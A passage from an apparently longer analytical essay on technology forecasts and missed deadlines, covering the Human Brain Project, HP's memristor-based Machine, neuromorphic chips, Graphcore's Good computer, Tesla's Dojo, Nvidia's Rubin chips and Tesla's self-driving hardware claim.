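In 2014, within a year of the project's start, Markram and the other two members of its executive committee cut much of the research on cognitive neuroscience, which studies how the brain produces abilities such as memory and language. A network of 18 laboratories left. More than 150 scientists signed a letter saying that the project was badly managed and had partly lost its scientific direction. An independent committee then told the project to state its goals more clearly and restore the cognitive research. In February 2015, the board replaced the three-person executive committee with a larger one.

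After that, the project concentrated on tools and on smaller scientific questions. Its researchers made an atlas of about 200 brain regions and a map of around 5 million neurons in part of the hippocampus, an area important for memory. They also started a clinical trial in 11 French hospitals to test whether computer models of patients' brains could help surgeons find the source of epileptic seizures. The project combined its tools and data in an online platform called EBRAINS, which outside researchers can use for their own simulations.

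The project ended in September 2023 without a simulation of the whole human brain. Yves Frégnac, a neuroscientist on the project, said, "I don't see the brain; I see bits of the brain." Timothy O'Leary, a neuroscientist outside the project, doubted that it would have received its funding without a "ridiculously ambitious goal". If he is right, the ten-year forecast helped the project get funded even though it was wrong. JIPDEC's forecasts for the Fifth Generation similarly helped justify public spending.

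The European Commission's *Human Brain Project 10 years assessment* (2024) was much more favourable. It credited the project with "a new paradigm of digital neuroscience" and praised the atlases, the simulation platforms, the medical work and the progress on brain-like chips. The EU had paid two-thirds of the project's cost, so the Commission was judging its own investment. Its praise is compatible with the critics' account, because the project could produce good tools for studying the brain without producing the whole-brain simulation that Markram had forecast.

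### Markram's explanation

In 2020, an interviewer asked Markram whether he had failed. He answered that his team had not yet completed a digital brain but had passed most of the key milestones, as Mackenzie reports in *The Markram Interviews Part Three*. He had expected neuroscientists everywhere to start sharing their data in common formats, but they did so much more slowly than he had hoped. He also said that his public remarks were "vision statements" that the media had exaggerated, and that the real scientific goals were in the grant documents.

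The point about data is the more convincing part of his answer, because the forecast depended on data that Markram didn't control. He could hire programmers and buy computer time, but he couldn't make thousands of other laboratories measure what he needed and publish it in a usable form. If he had published a list of his assumptions, other neuroscientists could have challenged in 2009 the assumption that those laboratories would supply the data.

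The defence that Markram was describing a vision resembles Bibel's defence of the Fifth Generation project and has the same weakness. "We can do it in 10 years" is a claim about what is possible by a certain date. Markram allowed for failure when he said "if we do succeed" about the hologram, but he never said how likely failure was.

By then, his team had an algorithm to connect the roughly 11 million neurons of the mouse neocortex, the brain's outer layer, through 88 billion predicted connections. Few measurements existed, so they had to infer most of this wiring from general rules. Markram now expected a first draft of the whole mouse brain between 2024 and 2028. Eleven years after his ten-year forecast, he gave no date for simulating the human brain. That would need a computer 1,000 times more powerful than the one he was using, and it was "not yet on the Blue Brain's roadmap".

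### Where brain simulation stands in 2026

The components have advanced at very different speeds. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) reviews progress since Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap. Scanning and tracing have improved greatly. Researchers have mapped the complete wiring of several adult fruit fly brains, and the cost per neuron has fallen from about $16,500 for the original worm map to roughly $100 in recent work on zebrafish larvae. Much of the saving came from AI programs that trace neurons automatically.

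A human brain is still far too expensive to map. At $100 for each of its 86 billion neurons, the map would cost $8.6 trillion. The chart in *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) shows costs falling towards $1 per neuron by 2030, which would bring the total below $100 billion, but this is an extrapolation. Mammalian neurons are also larger and more complicated than those of a fish larva, so people need more time to correct the software's mistakes. According to Schons in *Building Brains on a Computer*, the Wellcome Trust estimated in 2023 that imaging a mouse brain would cost $200–300 million and human corrections another $7–21 billion.

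Computing has come closer to what is needed. Researchers have run simplified networks approaching the size of a human brain on large clusters of graphics chips. Zanichelli and colleagues found that the main hardware limits for simulating mammalian brains are now memory and the speed of communication between chips, rather than raw processing power. Sandberg had left memory out of his model, assuming it would be sufficient many years before processing power was.

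Knowledge of how neurons behave is furthest behind. Researchers can record far more neurons at once than in 2008, for example about a million in a mouse's cortex. But no method can yet record every electrical pulse from more than 90% of the neurons in any animal's brain at once, and no one can reliably predict what neurons will do from a wiring map. Carboncopies, an organisation that maintains its own roadmap to brain emulation, likewise describes rapid progress in mapping structure and continued difficulty recording from living brains.

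The worm is the clearest evidence that scanning and computing power are not the main obstacles. Its wiring has been available for 40 years, and a network of 302 neurons is tiny by the standards of modern computing. Some models reproduce particular behaviours of the worm, but scientists still lack the measurements to build one that works as the real nervous system does. In 2008, Sandberg and Bostrom saw no obstacle to attempting to emulate an invertebrate, but The Transmitter's *Whole-brain, bottom-up neuroscience* (2026) still proposes the worm for "a first actual attempt".

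This is a reason to change the inputs of Sandberg's model. In his main version, computing was usually the last component to arrive, but the evidence since then makes neuroscience more likely to be last. That makes the date harder to estimate, because he had no trend or reference class for neuroscience.

The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation*, published in May 2026, puts human brain emulation "a few decades away", which roughly agrees with Sandberg's range. This is weak confirmation, because the field is small and the same people appear repeatedly. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation. The article relies on their report, and one of them works at the institute. The article also says that researchers could emulate a complete fruit fly or zebrafish larva brain in three to eight years. That forecast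 can be checked between 2029 and 2034, long before any forecast for the human brain.

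## HP's memristor and the computer planned around it

In August 2010, Hewlett-Packard (HP) and the South Korean chip manufacturer Hynix agreed to turn a laboratory device, the memristor, into commercial computer memory. Stan Williams, who led the research at HP, expected products by the end of 2013. HP later planned an entire computer around the memristor, called The Machine, with its own operating system. In 2016 the company gave up its plan to sell The Machine, whose prototypes contained only conventional memory.

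HP's forecast should have been much easier to get right than Markram's, because HP needed chips from one manufacturer with which it had a contract. Markram had needed data from thousands of laboratories that had no obligation to provide it.

### One memory instead of two

A memristor is an electrical component whose resistance depends on the current that has already passed through it. Leon Chua, an engineer at the University of California, Berkeley, predicted it mathematically in 1971, and HP announced a working one in 2008. MIT Technology Review (2015) describes HP's version as a stack of titanium dioxide films, a few nanometres thick, between two electrodes. A voltage pushes oxygen atoms from one layer into another, which opens a path for the current and lowers the resistance about a thousandfold. Reversing the voltage closes the path. The resistance stays the same when the power goes off,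 so the memristor can store a bit, with low resistance representing 1 and high resistance representing 0.

Ordinary computers need two kinds of memory. Storage, such as a hard drive or a flash chip, holds a lot of data and keeps it without power, but it is slow. Working memory, usually DRAM, is at least 10,000 times faster but loses its data without power, so the computer has to keep copying data between the two. HP estimated that about a third of the code in a typical data-analysis program does only this copying. It expected memristors to be fast enough for working memory and dense enough for storage, so that a single pool of memory could do both jobs.

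Existing software would have wasted much of the benefit. Operating systems control what is copied into working memory and when, and most programs are designed around waiting for data. Greg Papadopoulos, a former computer architect at HP, warned in Vance (2014), *With 'The Machine,' HP May Have Invented a New Kind of Computer*, that the operating system alone would be a massive effort. HP planned two operating systems. The first, Linux++, adapted the widely used Linux system. HP intended to release it in 2015 with a program that imitated the missing hardware, so that programmers could start early. The second, Carbon, which HP's engineers were writing from scratch for a computer with one memory, was at least two years further off.

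### The promised dates

On 31 August 2010, Williams told the trade journal EE Times that products containing the new memory were due by the end of 2013 (LaPedus, 2010, *HP, Hynix to Commercialize the Memristor*). In October 2011, he told a conference in Seville that HP planned to market a competitor to flash within 18 months. HP's spokeswoman, Elisa Greene, told Mearian (2011) that the press had misinterpreted him and that the end of 2013 was a goal rather than a promise.

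By July 2012, Williams was forecasting only "something technologically viable by the end of next year" and gave no date for sales (interview in Brown, 2012, *How Atomic Scale Devices Are Transforming Electronics*). Knight, in *HP pushing back memristor technology debut until at least 2014*, interpreted this as a delay.

In 2013, HP's chief technology officer, Martin Fink, said that 100-terabyte memristor drives would arrive in 2018, according to The Register's *HP starts a memristor-based space program to launch ... THE MACHINE* (2014). He and the chief executive, Meg Whitman, announced The Machine in June 2014, and Whitman said it would be available by the end of the decade. *HP Puts Memristors At The Heart Of A New Machine* (Morgan, 2014) described HP's roadmap, with sample memristor chips in 2015 and memory modules in 2016.

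In April 2015, Fink and Williams said the first prototype chips could arrive in 2016. Two months later, Fink announced that The Machine would start with DRAM instead. "We way over-associated this with the memristor," he told the New York Times, according to Engadget's *HP abandons futuristic tech for its futuristic supercomputer*.

| Year of statement | Speaker | Product and promised year | Wait in calendar years |
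|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | Williams | First products, 2013 | 3 |
| 2011 | Williams | Replacement for flash, 2013 | 2 |
| 2012 | Williams, as the press understood him | First products, 2014 | 2 |
| 2013 | Fink | Storage drives, 2018 | 5 |
| 2014 | HP's roadmap | Memory modules, 2016 | 2 |

The expected wait for a project that is on schedule gets one year shorter each year. HP's was three years in 2010, two years in 2011 and 2012, and five years in 2013, so it grew by an average of eight months a year.

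The 2014 roadmap brought the wait back to two years, partly because it was for a different product. The wait had therefore shortened by only one year between 2010 and 2014, or three months per year. At that rate, the remaining two-year wait would have taken eight years, and the modules would have arrived in 2022. The same calculation in 2013 gives no arrival date, because the wait was still growing. With so few statements, the rate of slippage is too unstable to produce a forecast, but by 2013 the slippage was a good reason to distrust HP's next date.

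The expected date for The Machine barely changed. In June 2014 it was the end of the decade, and a year later SiliconANGLE's *Get ready for The Machine* (2015) reported that a finished product was five years away. HP kept to that date by removing the delayed component from the design. Anyone who followed only the date would have thought the project was on schedule, but HP dropped the product 17 months later.

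Fink and Williams said in 2015 that people had misinterpreted the earlier remarks about 2013. This is hard to accept, since Greene had confirmed in 2011 that a product by 2013 had "always been the goal". She was right that HP had never guaranteed it, but like Markram, HP gave no probability for the date.

HP was also relying on another company, now called SK hynix, to make the chips. SK hynix (2010) gave no date when it announced the agreement. When asked in 2015 whether prototypes were feasible in 2016, its spokesman said, "There is no specific time line."

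### Why the chips did not arrive

The engineers had not finished the memristor. In 2014, Kirk Bresniker, chief architect at HP Labs, said in *Scientific American*'s *Transistor Successor Set to Bring on "The Machine" Age Soon* that HP and its partners were still searching the periodic table for the best combination of elements. They also needed a process for putting memristors on standard chips at a reasonable cost. In 2015, Hynix was sending HP silicon wafers that researchers could use to test memristors one at a time, but not to run a computer.

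Single memristors had survived trillions of switches, but Dmitri Strukov, lead author of HP's 2008 memristor paper, pointed out that it was not yet clear whether large arrays would perform as well. Arrays are a much harder test because they contain so many cells. One gigabyte of memory needs about 8 billion cells at one bit each, so if one in a million fails, 8,000 are bad. Manufacturers can add spare cells and correct some errors, but that takes space and money.

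Justin Rattner, Intel's chief technology officer, had warned about this gap in early 2011. In the Communications of the ACM article *Memristors*, he said people should be "very suspicious" of anyone who promotes a new memory before building a large chip. Intel was working on a rival memory, so he was hardly neutral, but his test was good, and HP's memristors never passed it.

Even a reliable chip would have been expensive at first. Memory becomes cheap when factories make it in enormous volumes, but The Register's *Never-never chip tech Memristor shuffles closer to death row* argued in 2016 that HP's server business might be the only customer. Williams had seen this problem in 2010 and hoped other memory manufacturers would also make memristors and compete on price. Meanwhile, flash drives became faster, which narrowed the gap memristors were supposed to fill. Progress in ordinary processors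 had eroded the advantage of ICOT's special machines in the same way.

Hynix had its own reason to move slowly. It was a major producer of flash, and Williams said in 2012 that memristors would "cannibalize its existing business". Hynix had also been developing several rival types of memory from the beginning. Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE), which took over the project when HP split in two in 2015, later said that Hynix had spent most of its investment budget on conventional memory and flash, leaving too little to develop memristors aggressively. HPE's account appears in The Register's *RIP HPE's The Machine product, 2014-2016*. HPE had an interest in blaming its partner, but Williams had predicted the conflict with Hynix's flash business while HP and Hynix were still on good terms.

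Williams said in 2012 that "the science and technology are the easy part". He expected economics, investment and market readiness to be harder, and said any chip factory with the right knowledge could make memristors "tomorrow". He was right that economics would be an obstacle, as it was with Hynix, but Bresniker's account two years later shows that the technology was hard too. The economic and technical problems also made each other worse, since a manufacturer with little to gain from a new memory will spend less on solving its production problems.

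Williams's own figures should have made him more cautious. He estimated that development costs at least ten times as much as research, and commercialization ten times as much as development, which makes research about 1% of the total. If HP had finished only the research, nearly all the spending was still ahead, yet he expected a viable product in 18 months.

### The prototype and its software

In June 2015, HP promised a prototype of The Machine within a year. It would have 2,500 processor cores and 320 terabytes of DRAM, according to eWeek (2015). HPE showed a first version in November 2016 and a more complete one in May 2017. The second had 1,280 cores and 160 terabytes, about half what HP had planned, and it was 11 months late.

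In *HPE Unveils New Prototype of Memory-Driven Computer*, Feldman (2017) describes a prototype made of 40 connected units, each with its own processor chip. Optical fibres joined the units so that their memory behaved as a single store, and batteries kept the DRAM from losing its contents. HPE demonstrated the prototype with a program that looked for signs of a break-in on a simulated company network.

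Much of the design therefore worked. In 2015, Fink had expected the optical connections to be the last component ready, around the end of the decade, but they were already running in the 2016 prototype. The prototype lacked the memory that HP's roadmap had scheduled for 2016. HP had been wrong about which component would be ready last, as Sandberg probably was about brain emulation.

It is unclear how much faster the computer was. Feldman (2016), in *HPE Unveils Prototype of "The Machine"*, reports company claims of a 15-fold improvement for one kind of data analysis and up to 8,000-fold for financial models, with little detail to support them. The Register considered the largest figure theoretical. HPE thought the design could grow to an exabyte (a million terabytes) of memory, but Feldman calculated that this much DRAM would cost billions of dollars, so a commercial version needed cheaper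 memory.

The prototype ran Linux rather than Carbon. HPE planned to use some of its open-source code, including a version of Spark, a system for processing large data sets, in its existing servers. It relied on outside programmers to write further applications for computers with very large memories. HP's own programmers had been preparing for a type of memory that never became available, and their software, like the Fifth Generation's language KL1, had its best chance of being used on ordinary machines.

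In its November 2016 roadmap, HPE promised a new permanent memory for its servers in 2018 or 2019. By then it was working with another manufacturer, SanDisk, on a similar technology. The expected wait was two to three years, about the same as in 2010.

### Resistive memory in 2025 and 2026

Most companies now call the technology resistive memory, or ReRAM. HP and Hynix also used that name for their planned product, so later ReRAM chips are relevant to their forecast, although some writers reserve "memristor" for HP's version.

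The main commercial market is for small permanent memories inside processor chips, where ReRAM can replace flash. In December 2025, Texas Instruments licensed ReRAM from the Israeli company Weebit Nano for its embedded processors, the chips that control other devices (Weebit Nano, 2025). The chip manufacturer onsemi also took a licence that year, and other companies are designing the memory into security and battery-management products, as Design & Reuse reports. Products take time to follow a licence, and Israel Trade's *Israeli ASX-listed (ASX:WBT) Weebit Nano Licenses ReRAM Memory Technology to Texas Instruments* (2025) forecasts royalties from the Texas Instruments agreement only in the medium term.

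This is a much less demanding use than the one HP planned. Weebit's cells last for 100,000 to 1 million writes, according to TechRadar's *ReRAM is the replacement for (NAND) flash*, which is plenty for a control program that changes a few times a year. In working memory, a cell rewritten once a second would use up a million writes in less than 12 days, and many cells change far more often. Resistive memory is late as a replacement for flash inside processors, and the universal memory that The Machine needed still doesn't exist as a product.

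Resistive memory can also do calculations for AI, because a memristor can hold many values between its highest and lowest resistance. A neural network multiplies each input by the strength of a connection and adds the results. Engineers can store each strength as a memristor's conductance, which is how easily current flows through it. If two memristors with conductances of 3 and 5 millisiemens share an output wire, inputs of 0.2 and 0.1 volts produce currents of 0.6 and 0.5 milliamps, and the wire carries their sum, 1.1 milliamps. A large grid of memristors does thousands of these sums at once without moving the stored numbers to a processor.

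Such a grid may also tolerate faults that would ruin an ordinary memory. Slides published by the National Academies describe a test on handwritten digits that used a crude grid in which about 2% of the devices were bad.

In May 2026, the Californian company TetraMem announced a working AI chip of this kind, made by the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. The chip is meant for jobs such as processing speech in wearable devices, and Evertiq's *TetraMem announces 22nm RRAM analog IMC SoC milestone* (2026) reports that evaluation samples should follow in the second half of the year. Researchers at the University of California, San Diego, have run a small learning program on stacked resistive memory, where it classified data from a wearable sensor with about 90% accuracy. Maruccia's *RRAM hasn't delivered yet, but stacked memory is being pitched to run* notes that they still need to make the cells hold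 data for longer and at higher temperatures.

SK hynix has returned to the technology too. With TetraMem and the University of Southern California, it built an experimental memristor chip for AI in small devices. In *SK hynix and TetraMem collaborate on experimental chip to bolster energy efficiency*, Shilov (2026) found the chip's energy use promising but its performance unproven. Williams said in 2012 that it would be 20 years before anyone needed computers that work more like a brain. Companies are already building memristor chips for neural networks, but they have yet to show that customers will buy them.

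## AI chips with promised dates: brain-like chips, Graphcore, Tesla and Nvidia

In March 2022, the British chip company Graphcore promised to deliver a computer by 2024 with room for more parameters than the human brain. Parameters are the adjustable numbers in a neural network, and the brain's nearest equivalent is the strengths of its connections. In June 2024, Nvidia promised its Rubin generation of AI chips for 2026. Both deadlines were about two years away. Rubin chips began shipping in August 2026, but there is no public record that Graphcore finished its promised computer.

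Rubin was the next version of a product that already had customers and a large body of software. HP's memristor computer had neither, so perhaps promised dates are more reliable for successors than for new designs like HP's. Two other projects help to test this idea: a US defence programme to build brain-like chips, and Dojo, a computer Tesla designed to train its driving software.

### How chips compute with pulses

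The artificial neurons in a brain-like, or neuromorphic, chip send each other brief pulses called spikes. When a spike arrives through a connection, or synapse, the receiving neuron adds the strength of that synapse to a running total. Once the total reaches a threshold, the neuron sends its own spike and resets the total to zero.

Suppose a neuron has a threshold of 10 and receives spikes from three others through synapses with strengths of 4, 3 and 5. After the first spike its total is 4, and after the second it is 7. The third takes it to 12, so it fires. If only the first two had arrived, it would not have fired, and the neurons further along would have had no input to process. In many designs the total also leaks away over time, so spikes add up only if they arrive close together.

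This can save a lot of energy, because most neurons are silent at any moment and silent neurons require almost no computation. The chip also stores synapse strengths next to the neurons that use them. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (Patel and Singh, 2026) estimates that fetching a number from a separate memory chip takes roughly 1,000 times as much energy as doing arithmetic with it.

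Training a network is harder on a brain-like chip than on an ordinary one. The usual method improves a network through many tiny changes to its connections, but a tiny change usually doesn't affect whether a neuron fires. Programmers can train an ordinary network and convert it to a spiking one, which preserves its accuracy but often makes it slow, because the chip needs many time steps to represent each value with spikes. They can also train the spiking network directly by treating the jump at the threshold as a smooth slope.

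### What SyNAPSE aimed for and what IBM and Intel built

The US defence research agency DARPA started its SyNAPSE programme in 2008. Its call for proposals, which Modha (2008) quotes in *SyNAPSE*, described ordinary computers as a million to a billion times less efficient than biological systems in complex real-world environments. DARPA wanted electronics "scalable to biological levels", but the summary did not specify a number of neurons.

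HRL Laboratories, one of the contractors, was more specific. It planned two phases lasting two years in total, and said that later phases, for which it gave no date, would produce a technology with about 100 million neurons and one trillion synapses, according to Nanowerk's *Pioneering research to develop electronics that function like biological brains* (2008). IBM and its partners had a larger ultimate goal, a shoebox-sized computer with 10 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses that would use one kilowatt, according to Scientific American's *Brain-Inspired Computing Reaches a New Milestone*.

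In August 2014, an IBM team led by Dharmendra Modha, whose cat-brain simulation Markram had attacked, presented its TrueNorth chip. It had one million neurons and 256 million synapses and used about 70 milliwatts. In *One Giant Leap for the SyNAPSE Team, One Small Step for Mankind*, Modha (2014) wrote that the chip met DARPA's requirement of a million-neuron processor. The team had committed to 1,024 processing cores and delivered 4,096.

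Intel followed with a line of research chips called Loihi. The first had up to 130,000 neurons and 130 million synapses, according to *Contemporary implementations of spiking bio-inspired neural networks* (2024). In 2020, Intel agreed to supply Sandia National Laboratories with a system that could exceed one billion neurons. It delivered Hala Point, which has 1.15 billion neurons, in 2024.

| Target or system | Year | Neurons | Synapses | Synapses per neuron |
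|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRL's target for SyNAPSE | 2008 | 100 million | 1 trillion | 10,000 |
| IBM's ultimate goal | 2014 | 10 billion | 100 trillion | 10,000 |
| TrueNorth | 2014 | 1 million | 256 million | 256 |
| Loihi | 2018 | 130,000 | 130 million | 1,000 |
| 64 TrueNorth chips | 2019 | 64 million | 16 billion | 256 |
| Loihi 2 | 2021 | 1 million | 120 million | 120 |
| Hala Point (1,152 Loihi 2 chips) | 2024 | 1.15 billion | 128 billion | 111 |

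Hala Point has more than eleven times as many neurons as HRL's target but only 13% as many synapses. Chip makers usually advertise the number of neurons, which is easier to increase because a neuron needs only a few stored values, while each of its synapses needs its own.

After TrueNorth, Modha planned to build a rack of 4,096 chips with a trillion synapses. Five years later, the largest system that Modha (2019) reported had 64 chips. A computer with 100 trillion synapses would need about 390,000 TrueNorth chips. At 70 milliwatts each, they would use 27 kilowatts, 27 times IBM's goal of one kilowatt.

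### Why competitive software did not follow

Converting a C++ program to run on TrueNorth was "like using a hammer for a screw", Modha wrote in 2014. IBM therefore created a new programming language, program libraries and a training course. It also wrote a simulator that matched the chip spike for spike, so its programmers could start before the first chips existed. But almost nobody outside the project had a reason to learn the new language. IBM was still looking for customers when it presented the chip, according to Electronics360's *IBM Seeks Customers for Neural Network Breakthrough*.

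IBM has since retired TrueNorth. Its next chip, NorthPole, still keeps memory close to the processing, but Patel and Singh say it is not strictly a spiking design. They report that for image recognition it is up to five times as energy-efficient as Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip.

When Intel introduced Loihi 2 in 2021, it released Lava, an open-source programming framework, to speed up "progress toward commercial viability". Intel acknowledged in its technical brief that the field still had no common framework. *Neuromorphic Computing for Low-Power Artificial Intelligence* (Katti, Chaudhari and Jariwala, 2026) still lists software, training and a shortage of suitable applications as the main obstacles for Loihi 2. By the paper's figures, the chip can do nearly three times as many operations per unit of energy as the H100, so the hardware isn't the obvious weakness.

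The gap is widest in language models. The largest spiking language models are 100 to 1,000 times smaller than the models in everyday use, and Patel and Singh say that no neuromorphic chip can run a leading language model. *Neuromorphic Principles for Efficient Large Language Models on Intel Loihi 2* (2025) explains how researchers are trying to adapt ordinary language models to Loihi 2, which can skip connections and messages with a value of zero.

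Tobi Delbruck, who has worked on neuromorphic sensors for decades, now thinks that "slavishly imitating the brain was holding us back". In *NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026), he points out that ordinary digital chips kept improving and that engineers could design and manufacture very complex ones. He still expects phones, wearable devices and robots to use the idea of computing only when something changes. This is easier to sell than DARPA's much larger ambition of 2008.

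The market for neuromorphic hardware is still tiny. Analysts at Yole Group put worldwide sales of neuromorphic sensors and computers at $28 million in 2024, according to *In-Sensor-Memory Computing for Post-Von Neumann Intelligence*. IBM's group alone had received more than $225 million from US defence agencies since 2008, according to Modha (2026) in *The Long Arc*. Yole forecasts sales of $822 million in 2029, which would require sales to almost double every year.

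### Graphcore's Good computer

Graphcore named its planned computer after Jack Good, a British mathematician who wrote about an "ultraintelligent machine" in 1965. In *Graphcore announces roadmap to Ultra Intelligence AI Supercomputer*, Toon and Knowles (2022), the company's founders, gave a specification that anyone could check:

- more than 10 exaflops, meaning 10 billion billion arithmetic operations per second
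- up to 4 petabytes (4 million gigabytes) of memory
- AI models with up to 500 trillion parameters
- a price of about $120 million, depending on the configuration
- delivery "by 2024"

Toon and Knowles put the brain at more than 100 trillion parameters, so the computer would have had room for about five times as many. Graphcore used this comparison to justify the phrase "ultra-intelligence". The planned memory would have allowed 8 bytes for each of the 500 trillion parameters, which is enough to store them, but training a model is much harder than storing it.

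Training a 500-trillion-parameter model on the Good computer at full speed would take about 8,000 years if the training data grew in proportion to the model. OpenAI's GPT-3, a 2020 language model with 175 billion parameters, took about 3.1 × 10^23 operations to train, which the Good computer could have done in less than nine hours at full speed. A 500-trillion-parameter model is about 2,900 times larger, so it would need 2,900 times as much work for each piece of data and 2,900 times as much data, or about 8 million times as many operations. A model that used only one in a thousand of its parameters at a time would still take eight years.

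Simon Knowles admitted that Graphcore didn't know exactly what an ultra-intelligent machine would need, according to AIwire (2022). So although the specification was precise about the hardware, Graphcore could have built the computer exactly as described without achieving its larger aim of ultra-intelligence.

Graphcore never delivered the Good computer. Its 2022 accounts show revenue of only $2.7 million, and one Good computer would have cost about 44 times that. SoftBank, a Japanese investment group, bought Graphcore in July 2024 for a reported $500–600 million, according to Turing Post. Investors had once valued the company at $2.8 billion.

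Five months before SoftBank bought Graphcore, the data company PitchBook put the probability that Graphcore would go public at 97%. Even one miss counts heavily against a forecast that confident. Graphcore is now part of SoftBank, which invested another $457 million in it in 2026. Its engineers may still build large AI computers, but the promised date of 2024 has passed.

### Tesla's Dojo

Tesla trains its driving software on video from its cars, and it wanted a computer designed for that job, which it called Dojo. At its AI Day in August 2021, it presented Dojo's D1 chip and plans for the ExaPOD, a system with 3,000 of these chips and a speed of 1.1 exaflops. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, expected Dojo to be operating in 2022. At the next AI Day, in September 2022, Tesla scheduled the first ExaPOD for early 2023.

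Tesla said it was starting production of its Dojo supercomputer in July 2023. A company chart from that summer showed Tesla's computing power reaching 100 exaflops by October 2024, equal to about 90 ExaPODs. By January 2024, Musk was telling investors that Dojo was a long shot. Later that year, he expected it to match about 8,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips by year's end, or roughly 8 exaflops. Most of the 100 exaflops would therefore have had to come from other machines, and Tesla was buying large numbers of Nvidia chips at the same time.

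In August 2025, Tesla disbanded the Dojo team. Musk called Dojo's second generation an "evolutionary dead end" and moved the work to AI5 and AI6, chips that Tesla was designing mainly for its cars and robots. Reports of a partial revival appeared early in 2026. Patel and Singh call it "board-level", which suggests that Tesla would mount several of its newer chips on a shared circuit board instead of returning to Dojo's original design.

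Dojo missed its first date by only months, and Tesla got the machine running. But it didn't reach the more important stage of doing enough of Tesla's training to justify its cost. Like ICOT's special machines, Dojo competed with general-purpose chips that kept improving, although Tesla, unlike ICOT, had its own work to run on its machine.

### Nvidia's Rubin chips

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, presented the company's roadmap at the Computex trade fair in June 2024. It scheduled Blackwell chips for 2024, an improved Blackwell for 2025 and Rubin for 2026. HotHardware reported in *NVIDIA's AI Empire Crushes Q2 Estimates As Data Center Demand Soars* (2026) that Vera Rubin, which combines Rubin chips with a new Nvidia processor, had begun shipping in August, within the promised year.

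The date looks less impressive beside a roadmap Nvidia showed investors in October 2023, which put an unnamed successor to Blackwell, marked "X100", in 2025. If X100 became Rubin, which seems likely, Rubin arrived a year later than Nvidia first indicated, although a forecaster counting from June 2024 would call it on time.

Blackwell was also late, but only by about three months. In May 2024, Huang told investors that production would increase substantially between August and October. That August, Nvidia disclosed that it had changed the chip's mask, the pattern the factory uses to print the circuits, because too many chips were faulty. It moved the main increase in production to the quarter that began in late October, and sold $11 billion worth of Blackwell products in that quarter.

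An error in a new chip might have put a smaller company out of business. In *False Positives and False Negatives* (2026), Modha wrote that a mistake in a finished chip design "costs a year and the budget". Nvidia could fix Blackwell quickly because it had plenty of money, a large supplier eager to help, and customers willing to wait.

### Successor products and new designs

| Project | Software at the time of the promise | Customers at the time | Outcome |
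|---|---|---|---|
| TrueNorth | A new language, not yet written | None, but DARPA paid | Chip met its target, with little use |
| Good | Graphcore's existing tools | Few | No record of delivery |
| Dojo | Tesla's own driving programs, which needed adapting | Tesla itself | Limited use before Tesla ended it |
| Rubin | Nvidia's CUDA tools, in use since 2007 | Many | Shipped in the promised year |

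The product with the most software and customers has the best outcome, as the explanation predicts. A shorter forecast doesn't account for this, because Musk's first date for Dojo was about a year away and Nvidia's date for Rubin was about two years away.

The Good computer doesn't fit this explanation neatly, however. Toon and Knowles planned to build it from the next generation of Graphcore's processors and said the company's existing software would fully support it, so by those standards it was a successor too. But Graphcore didn't have enough sales to pay for such an expensive machine. The explanation works better if we replace "has software and customers" with "earns enough from existing customers to pay for the next version". We made this change after seeing the result, so it needs to be tested on new cases.

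TrueNorth is a partial counterexample. It was a completely new design without customers, yet it met its hardware target and had four times the promised number of cores. DARPA funded it in place of sales revenue, as the Japanese government had funded the Fifth Generation machine. Neither machine found many users.

Google's first tensor processing unit, or TPU, is a better counterexample. Google needed a chip to run neural networks it had already trained, and its engineers designed, built and installed one in 15 months, as Jouppi and colleagues report in *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* (2017). The design was new, but Google, like Tesla, already had the programs and was its own customer. But the first TPU had a narrower job than Dojo. It only ran trained networks and plugged into Google's existing servers, whereas Tesla needed a whole new computer that could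 train networks.

The Californian company Cerebras also got a new design to customers. It makes a single chip out of an entire silicon wafer, which manufacturers normally cut into many chips. The first chip already worked when Cerebras revealed it in 2019, and the company is now selling the third generation.

Neither Google nor Cerebras publicly promised a date for its first chip, so neither can be scored as early or late. A company that can pay for its own development may keep a new chip secret until it works, while one that needs investors or customers has a reason to announce a date early. New designs with publicly promised dates could therefore have a worse record than new designs in general.

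Four chosen cases can't settle the question. If exactly one of the four products was going to succeed, and the type of product made no difference, there would still be a one in four chance that it was Nvidia's. The cases are also famous partly because of how they turned out. A fair test would list all the AI chips announced in some period, with their promised dates and stages, and sort them into successors and new designs before anyone looked at the outcomes.

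Until then, the explanation is a reasonable starting point for a forecast, mainly because its mechanism is plausible. A forecaster using it would allow a few extra months for a successor like Blackwell and consider that a new design may never become a product. Nvidia's 2024 roadmap also included Rubin Ultra, a larger version of Rubin, for 2027.

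## Tesla's claim that its cars had the hardware to drive themselves

On 19 October 2016, Tesla announced that every car it was building had the hardware for full self-driving, at a safety level "substantially greater than that of a human driver". The software would come later, and Elon Musk told reporters that Tesla still had to validate it and get regulatory approval, but that "the foundation is laid" (Ferris, 2016, *All Tesla vehicles being produced now have full self-driving hardware*). Tesla later designed Dojo to train this software in a data centre, but the finished program had to run on a small computer inside each car, which customers were buying before anyone knew how large the program would be.

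Tesla's evidence was mostly a list of parts, and none of it could show that the car's computer was powerful enough. *All Tesla cars in production to now have full self-driving hardware* (Burgess, 2016) describes eight cameras with a range of up to 250 metres, 12 ultrasonic sensors for nearby objects, and a radar that worked through heavy rain, fog and dust. Musk tweeted that the new Tesla drove itself with no human input (WGBH, 2016), and the company released a video of a car doing so. Ashok Elluswamy, now Tesla's head of AI, testified in 2022 that Tesla had mapped the route beforehand and that drivers had taken over during practice runs (Reuters, January 2023). Tesla reported 550 miles of autonomous test driving to California's Department of Motor Vehicles for 2016, during which drivers took over 182 times, or about once every three miles.

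Tesla billed the feature as "Level 5", according to Morris (2016) in *Tesla Probably Won't Offer Autonomy Upgrades for Existing Vehicles*. Level 5 is the highest level on the industry's scale and means that a car can drive itself anywhere a person could. A Level 4 car needs no driver but works only in certain areas or conditions, and a Level 2 car needs a person to watch the road and take over when necessary.

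### Four computers

| Computer | Fitted to new cars | Driving without supervision |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware 2 | From October 2016 | Not capable, so Tesla replaced it for buyers of the self-driving package |
| Hardware 3 | 2019 to early 2023 | Not capable, as Musk said in April 2026 |
| Hardware 4, or AI4 | From 2023 | Runs robotaxis in parts of six cities |
| AI5 | Volume production expected in 2027 | Untested |

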